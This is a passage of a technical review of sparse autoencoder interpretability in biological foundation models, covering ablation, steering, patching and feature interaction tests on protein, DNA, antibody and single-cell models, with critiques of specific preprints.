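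The supervised SAEs matched the concepts better in all six models, which Zhang and McCoy say is expected because the TopK SAEs were trained without concept labels. The reconstruction scores are more informative, because in the last three models the supervised SAE also reconstructed the activations slightly better. In those models, lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't explain the TopK SAE's weaker match to the concepts. In the first three models, the supervised SAE's reconstruction was slightly less accurate.

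### Whether labels create the match

A supervised feature may match its label only because training forced it to, since a classifier with enough weights can fit even random labels.

Testing on new examples deals with part of this problem. For proteins, these examples should come from families that the dictionary never saw in training. A stricter test leaves out whole concepts. Zhang and McCoy do something similar with a method that doesn't train an SAE at all. They assume that each word has a vector **f** and each role a vector **r**, and approximate the activation as

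$$\mathbf{x} \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\,\mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\Big) + \mathbf{b}$$

Here vec turns the grid of products into one long vector. "Chef" as subject and "chef" as object then share a word vector, so what the model learns about one also applies to the other. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy left out some combinations of word and role, and the approximation still worked for them. SAEs they built directly from these vectors, using all the combinations, matched between 94.9% and 99.98% of comparisons. The success on the left-out combinations is harder to explain by labels alone, because separate labels for each combination wouldn't help with the missing ones.

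A protein model could in principle represent a cysteine at a particular position in a zinc finger the same way, with the amino acid as the word and the position as the role. A dictionary would then need one feature for each combination of amino acid and position, even though the network built them all from a few shared vectors.

Another check is reconstruction error, which should rise if the dictionary is forced to use a labelled direction that isn't present in the activations. ProtSAE reconstructs about as well as other SAEs, measured by how much of its original performance ESM-2 retains when the reconstruction replaces the activation. But this check is weak when the dictionary has tens of thousands of features, because the free features can compensate for a few useless reserved ones. A better check would train a second dictionary on shuffled labels and compare the two dictionaries' reconstruction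 error and predictions on new proteins.

### Predicting the error

Labels can recover a concept that the SAE left in its reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines how much of that error has a simple form that a better dictionary might capture.

Suppose the dictionary lacks a direction **d** of length 1, along which an activation has strength a. The error then contains a**d**. If the other directions in the activation are nearly at right angles to **d**, then a is about **d**ᵀ**x**, and the missing part is

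$$a\,\mathbf{d} \approx (\mathbf{d}\,\mathbf{d}^{\top})\,\mathbf{x}$$

Because this is a linear function of the activation, Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B so that B**x** was as close as possible to the error **e**. They fitted it on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

The linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, usually with an R² of 0.7 to 0.95. The cosine between B**x** and **x** was only about 0.5, so SAEs reconstructing every activation as slightly too short could explain only part of the linear error. That shortening alone would make B**x** point in the same direction as **x**.

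The linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that it contains directions a larger dictionary can learn. In the middle layers, the nonlinear remainder stayed about the same as dictionary size increased by several orders of magnitude, when the number of active features was fixed. A better method for choosing feature strengths hardly reduced it.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the error doesn't divide sharply into learnable and unlearnable parts. Restoring either part to the network's activations repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't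 harmless noise.

The same analysis would be useful for a protein SAE that appears to miss a concept such as "metal-binding site". If the missing information is in the linear part of the error, a larger or supervised dictionary will probably recover it. If it's in the nonlinear part, a larger dictionary may not help, and the concept could seem weak or scattered at every size.

### Redundant and mixed features

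A dictionary can also contain the right direction several times over. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that a good dictionary needs one feature for each concept and one concept for each feature, as well as full coverage, no unused features and only a few active ones per input. They tested more than 600 SAEs on language models and paid particular attention to the features that account for most of the activity. A feature's *dominance* on an input is its share of the total strength:

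$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{z_i(\mathbf{x})}{\sum_j z_j(\mathbf{x})}$$

To detect features that mix several concepts, Zhang and Wang have a language model describe each feature. A language model then uses the description to rank three new texts by how strongly the feature fires on them. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. The rankings were correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and was absent in two of the seven SAE designs, but ideally the most active features would be the clearest.

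The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some of these pairs result from what Zhang and Wang call *sharding*, in which several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the network's activations changed its output in nearly the same way. Yet the features fired 316 and 57 times in total, and only 7 times together. On average across the SAEs in a broader analysis, the two features fired at largely separate positions in 21.5% of pairs with similar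 decoder directions. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the other did, which is compatible with absorption.

Sharding could make a protein domain look distributed even when it lies along a single direction. If each of five features fires on a different subfamily of the domain, all five can fall below the F1 cut-off for a match. But if their decoder directions are nearly the same, one can add up their activations and score the sum as a single feature. That sum would have an F1 of 1 if each feature detected its own subfamily perfectly.

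A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for "the same direction", though, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Eight features spaced evenly around a circle are 45 degrees apart, so the redundancy score would count neighbours as duplicates. Adding up their strengths would still show that the concept is present but would lose the position on the circle. Before merging features, a researcher should check whether they respond to different values of the concept or only to the same value in different contexts.

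## Removing one feature at a time

Retraining a dictionary changes the description of a network but not the network itself. To find out whether the network relies on a feature, one has to remove the feature's contribution while the network runs and see whether the output changes.

### How a single-feature ablation works

For a zinc-finger feature in a protein model, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a protein and record its predictions for hidden residues.
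2. Run it again up to the layer that the SAE describes, and compute the feature's strength zⱼ at every residue.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution, zⱼ**d**ⱼ, from each activation, and run the remaining layers on the result.
4. Compare the new predictions with the old ones, separately for residues inside zinc fingers and for all others.

The subtraction leaves activations unchanged at residues where the feature is inactive, because zⱼ is zero there. Predictions at those residues can still change, since later layers pass information between positions.

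The *specificity ratio* compares the effect where the concept is present with the effect elsewhere. If Δₜ is the change in the output at position t, and T is the set of positions with the concept, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\big|\operatorname{mean}_{t \in T}\,\Delta_t\big|}{\big|\operatorname{mean}_{t \notin T}\,\Delta_t\big|}$$

If the log-probability of the correct residue falls by 0.30 in zinc fingers and by 0.05 elsewhere, the ratio of the two falls is 6. If it falls by 0.30 everywhere, the ratio is 1, so the feature matters but not for zinc fingers in particular. Falls of 0.003 and 0.0005 also give a ratio of 6, so readers need both the ratio and the size of the effect.

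This formula averages the changes before taking the absolute value. If an ablation raises half of the other predictions by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, even though every other prediction changed. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this.

Almost any feature that fires mainly on its concept should also give a ratio somewhat above 1, because ablating the feature changes activations only where it fires. A fairer baseline is to subtract a random direction with the same strength at the same positions.

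The size of the effect depends on two things. If gⱼ is the output's response to a small step along the feature's direction, removing the feature changes the output by roughly −zⱼgⱼ. The average of this product has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_j g_j] = \mathbb{E}[z_j]\,\mathbb{E}[g_j] + \mathrm{Cov}(z_j, g_j)$$

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that the covariance can have either sign. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and a step along it raises the output by 1 on the first half and lowers it by 1 on the second. Ablating the feature lowers the output by 0.5 on average. Adding it to every input, called *steering*, has an average effect of zero, so the two experiments can give different results for the same feature.

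A few very strong features can dominate the results because strength counts as well as sensitivity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from GPT-2, where the 50 top-ranked features had an average ablation effect of 0.0966 nats (a unit of log-probability) per prediction. After excluding the 2.3% of features that pointed even slightly along the main axis of variance, the new top 50 averaged 0.0130 nats. In Gemma-2-9B the drop was only from 0.0180 to 0.0152, so the problem varies between models.

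### Transcription factors in two DNA models

Ablation is especially useful for DNA models because matching features to annotations works less well in these models. *Hidden State Genomics* used SAEs for all 24 layers of Nucleotide Transformer v2 and found that correlation-based annotations were inconsistent across layers and too weak to support causal conclusions.

In the single-author preprint *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features* (July 2026), Ali trained TopK SAEs on Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2. Thousands of features seemed to match the binding motifs of transcription factors. The usual check compares the sequences on which a feature fires with a *position weight matrix*, a table of how often each base occurs at each position of a factor's binding site. Ali found that GC content and repetitive DNA caused hundreds of false matches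 in this check.

In random DNA with 50% GC, a motif of ten specific bases, all G or C, occurs about once in a million positions. With 70% GC, it occurs about once in 36,000, or 29 times as often. A feature that responds only to GC-rich DNA will therefore fire near many copies of the motif and look like a feature for the transcription factor that binds it. Repetitive DNA has a similar effect, because every copy of a repeated element contains the same chance resemblance to a motif.

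Ali's protocol removes these false matches by comparing sequences of similar composition and accounting for whether the factor binds them. Binding matters because most copies of a motif in a genome are never bound. Matching on composition may be slightly too strict, since the base content around a motif can affect binding, but a strict test is safer when there are hundreds of false matches.

Ali then ablated single features and measured the shift in the model's own predictions. The study tested 15 features for each of three factors (CTCF, GATA1 and REST) in both models. In each of these six conditions, the ablations confirmed between 7 and 14 of the 15 features. The two negative controls, scrambled binding labels and randomly chosen features, gave no detectable signal.

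Ablating features also avoids a problem with deleting the binding site from the input. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) replaced single bases with the letter N and found that this changes how DNABERT-2 divides up the sequence. A window of 512 bases is normally split into about 112 pieces, but into 142 after 20 replacements and 446 after 300. The output then changes partly because the pieces have changed, whereas an ablation inside the network leaves the pieces as they were.

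The controls make it unlikely that ablating just any feature would have produced Ali's result. But randomly chosen features may hardly fire at binding sites, in which case removing them would have little effect whatever they represent. A harder test would be to remove features that fire equally strongly at the same sites but track only GC content.

Ali concludes that the confirmed features represent binding in particular cell types and not just the presence of a motif. But both models take only DNA as input, and DNA is nearly identical in all of a person's cells, so the input doesn't indicate which type of cell a sequence comes from. The features can at most represent properties of the sequence that are common at sites bound in the cells studied, such as nearby motifs for partner proteins. A model needs other input to represent cell type. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific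 Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* studies EpiBERT, which also takes data on which stretches of DNA are accessible in a given cell. Steering EpiBERT between cell contexts closed only 11.2% of the gap in predictions, though this was 4.5 times as much as a random baseline.

### Why one factor has several features

In every condition, at least seven features affected predictions related to CTCF binding, so neither dictionary holds that concept in a single feature. Ali tested 15 features per condition, so the full number could be higher. The features are unlikely to be fully interchangeable copies, because removing any one copy would have left the predictions unchanged.

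Much of the spread could come from how the models split DNA into pieces. Nucleotide Transformer reads six bases at a time, and a binding site can start at any of the six places within a piece. The same CTCF site, about 19 bases long, can therefore be split in six different ways, each spanning about four pieces. A dictionary might need separate features for these versions even if the network later combines them into one concept.

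The features could also respond to different parts of the motif, to different surroundings, or to the same direction in different contexts, as in sharding. Comparing their decoder directions and testing a probe along any direction they share would help distinguish these possibilities, as it would for the HIV features in Nucleotide Transformer.

### Geneformer and scGPT

The largest set of single-feature ablations in biology comes from single-cell models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, a March 2026 preprint by Ihor Kendiukhov, catalogs SAE features from every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Kendiukhov ablated 50 features in each model, one at a time, and compared the effect on genes in the feature's annotated process with the effect on all other genes.

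| | Geneformer, layer 11 | scGPT, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median specificity ratio | 2.36 | 0.98 |
| Mean specificity ratio | 8.98 | 1.02 |
| Features with a ratio above 2 | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Features with a ratio above 10 | 6 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Variance explained by the SAE | 81.6% | 85.7% |

In Geneformer, most of the features affect the genes in their own process more than other genes. The median ratio between these two effects describes the features better than the mean, which depends on a few extreme ratios. The highest ratio, 114.5, belongs to a feature for the negative regulation of cell differentiation. Removing it changed the output by −0.208 for the target genes and by only 0.002 for the others, so the ratio is high largely because the second number is small. A feature for the mitotic spindle, which separates chromosomes when a cell divides, had a far larger effect on its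 target genes (−2.8) but a ratio of only 7.6.

All 50 features had rich annotations, so they may not be typical. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, later ablated all 4,065 features at Geneformer's layer 5 that fired often enough, and counted how many features in later layers each one affected. Eight of the 20 features with the widest effects (40%) had no annotation, close to the 46% among all features tested, so annotation is a poor predictor of a feature's influence.

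### Explaining the scGPT result

The ratio of 0.98 means that removing a feature from scGPT affected the process that feature was annotated with no more than anything else, though the features may still have some effect.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated 90 scGPT features and measured how features in later layers responded. The responses averaged 1.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 in Geneformer on cells from the same collection. These averages include only responses above 0.5, and a tiny but steady change can score highly on this measure. They still show that removing an scGPT feature has consistent effects inside the network.

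Kendiukhov's own explanation for the low ratio is the input. The activation data no longer included the expression levels that scGPT normally receives, so the ablation runs used 1.0 for every gene. The network was therefore processing cells unlike any in its training data. Several other explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Why the ratio could be near 1 | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic input | With all genes at the same level, nothing tells the network which processes are active | Repeat the ablations with real expression levels |
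| Distributed concept | Other features make good the loss | Remove all of the process's features together |
| Poor dictionary | The removed directions only partly match those the network uses | Ablate a direction found with labels in the raw activations, and retrain the SAE with other seeds |
| Different output format | Geneformer scores candidate genes, while scGPT predicts expression levels | Measure the same quantity in both, such as the response of later features for the same process |

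The test with real expression levels should come first, because the other tests are hard to interpret while the input is unrealistic. A distributed concept does not obviously explain the result by itself, because removing a feature that carries a tenth of a process should still affect that process more than other processes. The effect would be small, but the ratio would stay above 1 unless the remaining features compensated completely.

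The SAE could reconstruct well and still have a poor dictionary. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries for one astronomy model. All of them steered the model better than a random direction of the same size, but the differences between seeds were larger than the effect under study, and reconstruction quality didn't predict which dictionaries would steer well. If this also holds for single-cell models, a result from one dictionary per layer could change considerably with another seed.

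Kendiukhov also tested the reverse, whether changes to a cell affect the features. The test used cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. Of 100 such changes, 92 affected at least one Geneformer feature, but the affected features matched the known target genes for only 3 of 48 transcription factors. A dictionary trained on more varied cells raised this to 5 of 48, none of them among the original three.

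Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not the SAE. Two dictionaries of the same size and design are weak support for this, since both could miss the same information or spread it over many features. A classifier trained on the raw activations would be a better test. The atlas and both follow-up studies have the same single author and largely the same methods, so they don't independently confirm one another.

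### The comparison with singular value decomposition

In the atlas, Kendiukhov claims that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are "invisible" to singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds perpendicular axes and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each one. Kendiukhov counted a feature as visible if its direction had a cosine above 0.7 with any of the top 50 axes in its layer. Only 189 of the 82,525 features met that threshold.

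The test was almost certain to give this result. Each layer has about 4,600 features, so even if each of the 50 axes had matched a different feature perfectly, about 99% of the features would still have counted as invisible. A feature can also fail the test when it lies entirely within the space spanned by the top 50 axes. For example, an equal mixture of three axes has a cosine of only 0.58 with each.

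The result shows that the features are not the main axes of variance. Linear methods may still be able to find them, since every SAE feature is a direction that a linear probe could read. The full set of 1,152 axes can also describe any activation exactly.

The atlas also infers that Geneformer compresses concepts more than 70 times, with at least 82,525 in 1,152 dimensions, but this counts features from all 18 layers and the dimensions of only one. Within a layer, the ratio is about 4, which Kendiukhov set by choosing the dictionary size before training. The annotation rates are more informative. Only 14.3% of the features aligned with a main axis had biological annotations, against 52.5% of the rest, so a search along only the main axes would miss most of the biology.

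### Antibody features that predict without controlling

A feature can match a concept closely without controlling it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) reports this in p-IgGen, a small model that writes antibody sequences one residue at a time. The study looked at the J gene, one of the gene segments that cells combine to make an antibody. A classifier using TopK SAE features identified the human J gene IGHJ4 with an F1 of 0.98, and the best-matching features fired on the part of the antibody that this gene encodes.

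Haque and colleagues used steering rather than ablation to test whether features control the model's output. They added a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations while the model generated new antibodies. Strengthening the TopK features for IGHJ4 did not reliably produce more antibodies with that gene. Some of these features seem only to mark conserved positions. A researcher can use such a feature to identify which gene is present even if the feature does not influence the model's choice of gene.

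They then trained *Ordered SAEs*, which must reconstruct the activation from the first feature alone, then from the first two, and so on, with more weight on the early stages. This pushes general features to the front of the dictionary. Strengthening feature 12 raised the share of antibodies with IGHJ4 (a correlation of 0.94 with steering strength), and strengthening feature 49 lowered it (−0.98). Steering also worked for another J gene in two other antibody models, IgLM and ProGen2-OAS, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.99.

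The steerable features were harder to interpret. They fired broadly along the sequence instead of on the J region. This breadth may be why steering worked, since a model that generates a sequence from one end to the other has to select a J gene before it reaches the J region.

These correlations measure how steadily the share changed but don't show how much it changed. Feature 49 might also represent a different J gene, since a larger share of antibodies with one J gene means a smaller share with the others. The order of the features may not be the only reason for the better control. The Ordered SAEs for p-IgGen also had a quarter as many features as the TopK SAEs, were trained on about 100,000 sequences instead of 1.8 million, and used a different sparsity rule. A smaller dictionary tends to have broader features even without ordering, so a TopK SAE of the same size would be a useful comparison.

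The gap between prediction and control also occurs outside antibodies. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* selected features with large probe weights and then steered with them. The weights were typically more than 100 times as large as the steering effects.

### Why an ablation with no effect is ambiguous

If removing a feature changes nothing, the network may not use that feature, or a redundant copy may be enough on its own. For example, suppose a later neuron responds whenever the combined strength of two features exceeds 0.5, and both features have strength 1 in a kinase domain. Removing either one leaves a total of 1, so the neuron still responds.

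The copy could be another feature in the same dictionary, but it could also be in the part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained, which the subtraction doesn't change. It could be at other residues of the same domain, from which later layers can retrieve it. A later layer might also recompute the concept from the remaining information. For the same reasons, the features that Ali's ablations did not confirm could still represent binding.

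Partly redundant features can look necessary when they are removed one at a time. In Geneformer, most of the responses in later layers to removing a feature were decreases in activity. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that features carry necessary rather than redundant information, but also found that removing two features for the same process together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. A consistent decrease shows that later features use the removed feature, but they may also get the same information from others.

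The choice of test can also hide the effect of removing a feature. If the neighbouring residues make a hidden residue easy to guess, the network may predict it correctly without using the kinase feature. That feature could still matter for harder residues or for another output.

A probe trained to recognise the concept in a later layer's ordinary activations can help to separate these cases when applied during the ablation. If the probe still detects the concept, something other than the removed feature is supplying it. If the probe no longer detects the concept but the predictions stay the same, they probably don't depend on it.

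## Intervening on groups of features

When several features encode the same concept, removing them one at a time can miss their role because the remaining features compensate, so a researcher also has to remove them together. The effect of removing the group depends on how the features' separate effects combine.

### Measuring an interaction

If D is the damage to a prediction when one removes a set of features, the *interaction* of features A and B is

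$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

Suppose the damage is the fall in a protein model's accuracy on zinc-finger residues, in percentage points. The numbers below are invented.

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Regained by restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | 2 | 2 | 40 | 36 | 38 |
| Independent parts | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Joint code | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 | 0 |

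Copies and joint codes both produce an interaction because the effect of one feature depends on the other. If A and B are copies, A matters only when B is missing, whereas in a joint code A matters only when B is present. Reporting only how far the effects are from adding up doesn't distinguish these cases.

Removing both features and then restoring one distinguishes copies from a joint code. Restoring A brings back nearly all the lost accuracy if A and B are copies, but none if they form a joint code. For two features, this requires no runs beyond the single-feature removals, because a network with A restored is the same as one with only B removed.

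Restoring features becomes more useful in larger groups. If a concept has three perfect copies, removing any two does no damage, so every pair has an interaction of zero. But after all three are removed, restoring any one of them brings the prediction back. In another case, features A and B form a joint code, and C is a backup for the pair. While C is present, removing A, B or both does not change the prediction. After all three are removed, restoring either C alone or A and B together brings the prediction back, but restoring only A or only B does not.

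The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the damage. Suppose each of two features doubles the probability of the correct residue, which is 0.8 when both are present. Removing either one lowers it to 0.4, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. The interaction is then 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2 in probability, but zero in log-probability.

An SAE's dictionary can itself create interactions between features, because when two feature directions overlap, changing one also changes the reading along the other. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, reduced this effect in Gemma 2 2B by making an SAE's feature directions closer to perpendicular and then retraining the model around the SAE.

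### What removing and restoring each miss

Many experiments use *activation patching*, which replaces part of an activation with its value from a run on another input instead of setting it to zero. Patching a value from a changed input into a normal run resembles removing the component, and patching a normal value into a run on the changed input resembles restoring it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the difference between the two effects is the component's interaction with the rest of the network.

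Researchers tested this on a well-studied task in GPT-2, completing a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads copy the name to the output, and backup heads take over if those are disabled. The backup heads scored low on removal. Heads that detect a repeated name scored near zero on restoration, because they matter only when other heads are also active. A ranking based on removal alone can therefore miss redundant copies, and one based on restoration alone can miss members of a joint code.

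The size of the problem depends on the inputs. When the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. In a version of the name task with less similar inputs it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a bound that explains this:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\boldsymbol{\delta}_M\|\;\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_B\|\;\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

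INT is the interaction, **δ**_M is how far changing the input moves the component, and **δ**_B is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. The last factor measures how curved the output Ψ is as a function of the activation. The interaction is zero if the later layers act linearly over this range.

Removing more components can also have a smaller effect than removing fewer. In the smallest GPT-2, patching all 144 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, whereas patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Some of the other heads probably reduce the preference for the right name, so patching them too offsets part of the drop.

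### Contact prediction in ESM-2

The most detailed group intervention in a protein model comes from Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, a preprint from August 2025. They studied how the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 predicts contacts, the pairs of residues that touch in the folded protein.

The researchers hid most of a protein, leaving visible only two segments that touch each other and some of the residues on either side. The model fails to predict the contacts until enough neighbouring residues are visible, and then its accuracy jumps. For the enzyme MetXA, revealing two more residues raised the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58. For TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86. This gave them two nearly identical inputs for each protein, one on which the model succeeds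 and one on which it fails.

They described the activations at eight layers with SAEs from Adams and colleagues, each with 4,096 features. For every feature at every residue, they replaced the value in the successful run with the value from the failing input and measured how far the score fell. They then kept the most important feature–residue pairs at their successful values, set the rest to their failing values, and looked for the smallest number of kept pairs that preserved 70% of the score. That number was 2,401 for MetXA (0.022% of all pairs) and 1,801 for TOP2 (0.015%).

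These percentages understate the mechanism's size. An SAE leaves most features at zero for any given residue, and replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. If 64 features were active at each residue, as in the ESMC dictionary, a protein of 400 residues would have about 205,000 active pairs across eight layers. MetXA's 2,401 pairs would still be only 1.2% of them.

The count also covers only what differs between the two inputs. A feature that is equally strong in both may be essential for predicting contacts, but patching can't reveal this. A smaller set might also be enough. Nainani and colleagues ranked the pairs by their separate effects, so copies could rank low even if one of them could replace several higher-ranked pairs.

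Some of the information bypasses the features. When the researchers set every feature at layer 8 to its failing value but left the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, MetXA still scored 0.255 and TOP2 scored 0.59. For TOP2 this is more than two thirds of the full score, so they left this layer out of the detailed analysis. The features they found are sufficient only in combination with the reconstruction error.

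### Motifs, domains and how their effects combine

To interpret the features, Nainani and colleagues looked for the smallest sufficient set in one layer at a time, leaving the other layers unchanged. In MetXA, this set had 30 pairs at layer 4, 11 at layer 8 and 50 at layer 12.

Many layer-4 features respond to very short patterns, which the researchers call motifs. One activates two residues before an isoleucine, and at one position in MetXA it activates only when the researchers reveal the isoleucine. Some features in layers 8 and 12 detect whole domains. The researchers checked 23 of these against labelled proteins, and 18 separated proteins with the domain from those without it at an AUC of 0.95 or higher.

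The preprint gives the effect of removing some groups of features both separately and together, so one can calculate their interactions.

| Layer in MetXA | Groups removed | Separate falls in score | Combined fall | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Motif detectors that include a newly revealed residue; other motif detectors | 0.0863; 0.0501 | 0.132 | −0.0044 |
| 8 | Detectors for MetXA's own domain; detectors for other domains | 0.015; 0.0597 | 0.0742 | −0.0005 |
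| 12 | Detectors for MetXA's own domain; detectors for other domains | 0.0192; 0.072 | 0.093 | 0.0018 |

The researchers seem to have measured the combined falls separately, since they differ slightly from the sums. If so, the groups act almost independently, though features within a group could still duplicate each other or work jointly. The similarity of the two inputs also tends to keep interactions small, as the bound above implies.

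In both later layers, detectors for other domains mattered more than those for MetXA's own domain. The layer-12 group includes detectors for methyltransferases and aldolases. Nainani and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 checks a protein against related folds. Several of these features may instead share a direction for a general structural pattern, which the SAE has divided among protein families. Removing only their shared direction and comparing the damage would help decide between the two explanations.

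To test whether the domain detectors depend on the motif detectors, the researchers used *path patching*. They set a motif feature to its failing value and recorded how a later domain feature changed. In a new successful run, they set only the domain feature to the recorded value and measured the contact score. This isolates the part of the motif feature's effect that passes through that domain feature.

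In MetXA, four kinds of motif detector affected the score through a detector for the protein's own domain, the alpha/beta-hydrolase fold. In TOP2, six motif detectors led to a single domain detector at layer 16. The strongest connections, about a fifth of those tested, accounted for three quarters of the total effect. Among these, nearly every late domain detector had a direct input from a motif detector.

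The researchers call this *gating*, but their test shows a weaker kind of dependence. A gate would keep the domain detector off unless the right motif was present. The same results could arise if each motif added a little to the detector's strength and any few of them were enough. Removing the motifs in pairs and restoring them one at a time would show whether the detector requires them jointly or adds up their contributions. The evidence for either mechanism comes from two proteins that the researchers chose because the proteins' scores jump.

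### Redundancy in Geneformer

For single-cell models, Kendiukhov's circuit-mapping preprint of March 2026 removed Geneformer features in groups of three. Each of the eight groups had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven groups, all three features had annotations for the same or a related process, such as mitosis or vesicle transport. The other group combined DNA damage with mitosis. Kendiukhov removed every possible combination of the three in 200 cells and measured how features at layer 17 responded. The summary measure is

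$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

where d is the size of the effect. The average was 0.59 for the seven same-process groups, and the pairs within the groups had ratios between 0.72 and 0.78. Of 5,000 responses, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and only seven were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the circuits are massively redundant.

But copies that can replace each other would have the opposite effect. In the invented example of redundancy, the ratio is 40 / (2 + 2) = 10, while for the joint code it is 40 / 80 = 0.5. The results therefore don't show that Geneformer has backup features. Kendiukhov's "redundancy" is better described as overlap, meaning that removing different features does some of the same damage.

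Features that act one after another would produce such overlap. In the companion study of single features, Kendiukhov found that removing a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 strongly weakened another at layer 5, and removing the one at layer 5 weakened a cell-division feature at layer 17. If the layer-0 feature acts mainly through the layer-5 feature, removing both does little more than removing either one, even though neither is a spare copy of the other. A lower limit on the response also produces overlap, since a later feature's strength can't fall below zero however many of its inputs are removed.

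The measure itself may also lower the ratio. According to the companion study, d is the average change divided by a standard deviation, which seems to be that of the changes across cells. Suppose removing any one of n features changes a later feature by m on average, with a standard deviation of s. If the changes add up exactly and vary independently between cells, the combined change has an average of nm and a standard deviation of only √n · s. The ratio is then

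$$\frac{nm / (\sqrt{n}\,s)}{n \cdot m/s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for groups of three, close to the published 0.75 and 0.59, so features that don't interact could have produced these ratios. The same arithmetic would hide most cases in which features have more effect together than separately. Repeating the calculation with the average changes, without dividing by a standard deviation, would show whether the features interact.

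One result does suggest that features in a group overlap. When two features were already missing, removing the third added little, with medians from 0.006 to 0.184. If all three effects were equal, dividing by the standard deviation would shrink the third feature's contribution to about 0.32 of its size when removed alone, so the division doesn't obviously explain values near zero. But the third feature may have had a weak effect in those groups.

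The group that mixed DNA damage with mitosis had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than most of the others. If the ratio measured how much features share a concept, features from different processes should overlap less. One mixed group is not enough to support a conclusion, especially because DNA damage can halt cell division. Groups of unrelated features would be a better control.

### Effects that don't add up

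*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a similar problem for whole model components. The analysis compared the total effect of patching with the sum of the components' separate effects. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the gap was larger than measurement error could explain, and the median lower bound on the gap was 72.5% of the total effect. Because the gap comes from interactions between components, it is a good reason not to rank them by their separate effects, but its size doesn't show whether the components are copies, joint codes or chains.

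In the same paper, Kendiukhov removed groups of attention heads from Geneformer. Kendiukhov ranked the 324 heads by how well their attention matched known gene regulation, then tested how well the model's attention predicted which genes respond when researchers suppress another gene. The AUC was 0.704 with all heads and 0.701 without the 50 top-ranked heads, which was not a significant difference. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov interprets this as distributed redundancy.

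The finding that removing attention heads did little damage is weak evidence for redundancy, because the test used a task that Geneformer does poorly. A gene's variance, without any model, predicted the responses with an AUC of 0.881. If Geneformer hardly uses regulatory knowledge for this task, removing the heads that seem to contain that knowledge will do little damage, whether or not it is also stored elsewhere.

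Some of the removals may also have been unable to change the score. Removing all the heads in layer 14, or the feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15, left it at exactly 0.704, which is also the score for attention at layer 13. If the test read attention from that layer, removing later parts of the model could not have affected the result.

Like the single-feature results, these carry limited weight because they come from preprints by the same single author. The circuit-mapping study also credits its companion with an earlier result on 20 pairs of features, but the companion reports testing only single features. An independent replication that reports raw effect sizes would be more useful than further analysis of the same runs.

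### A curved manifold that a language model uses

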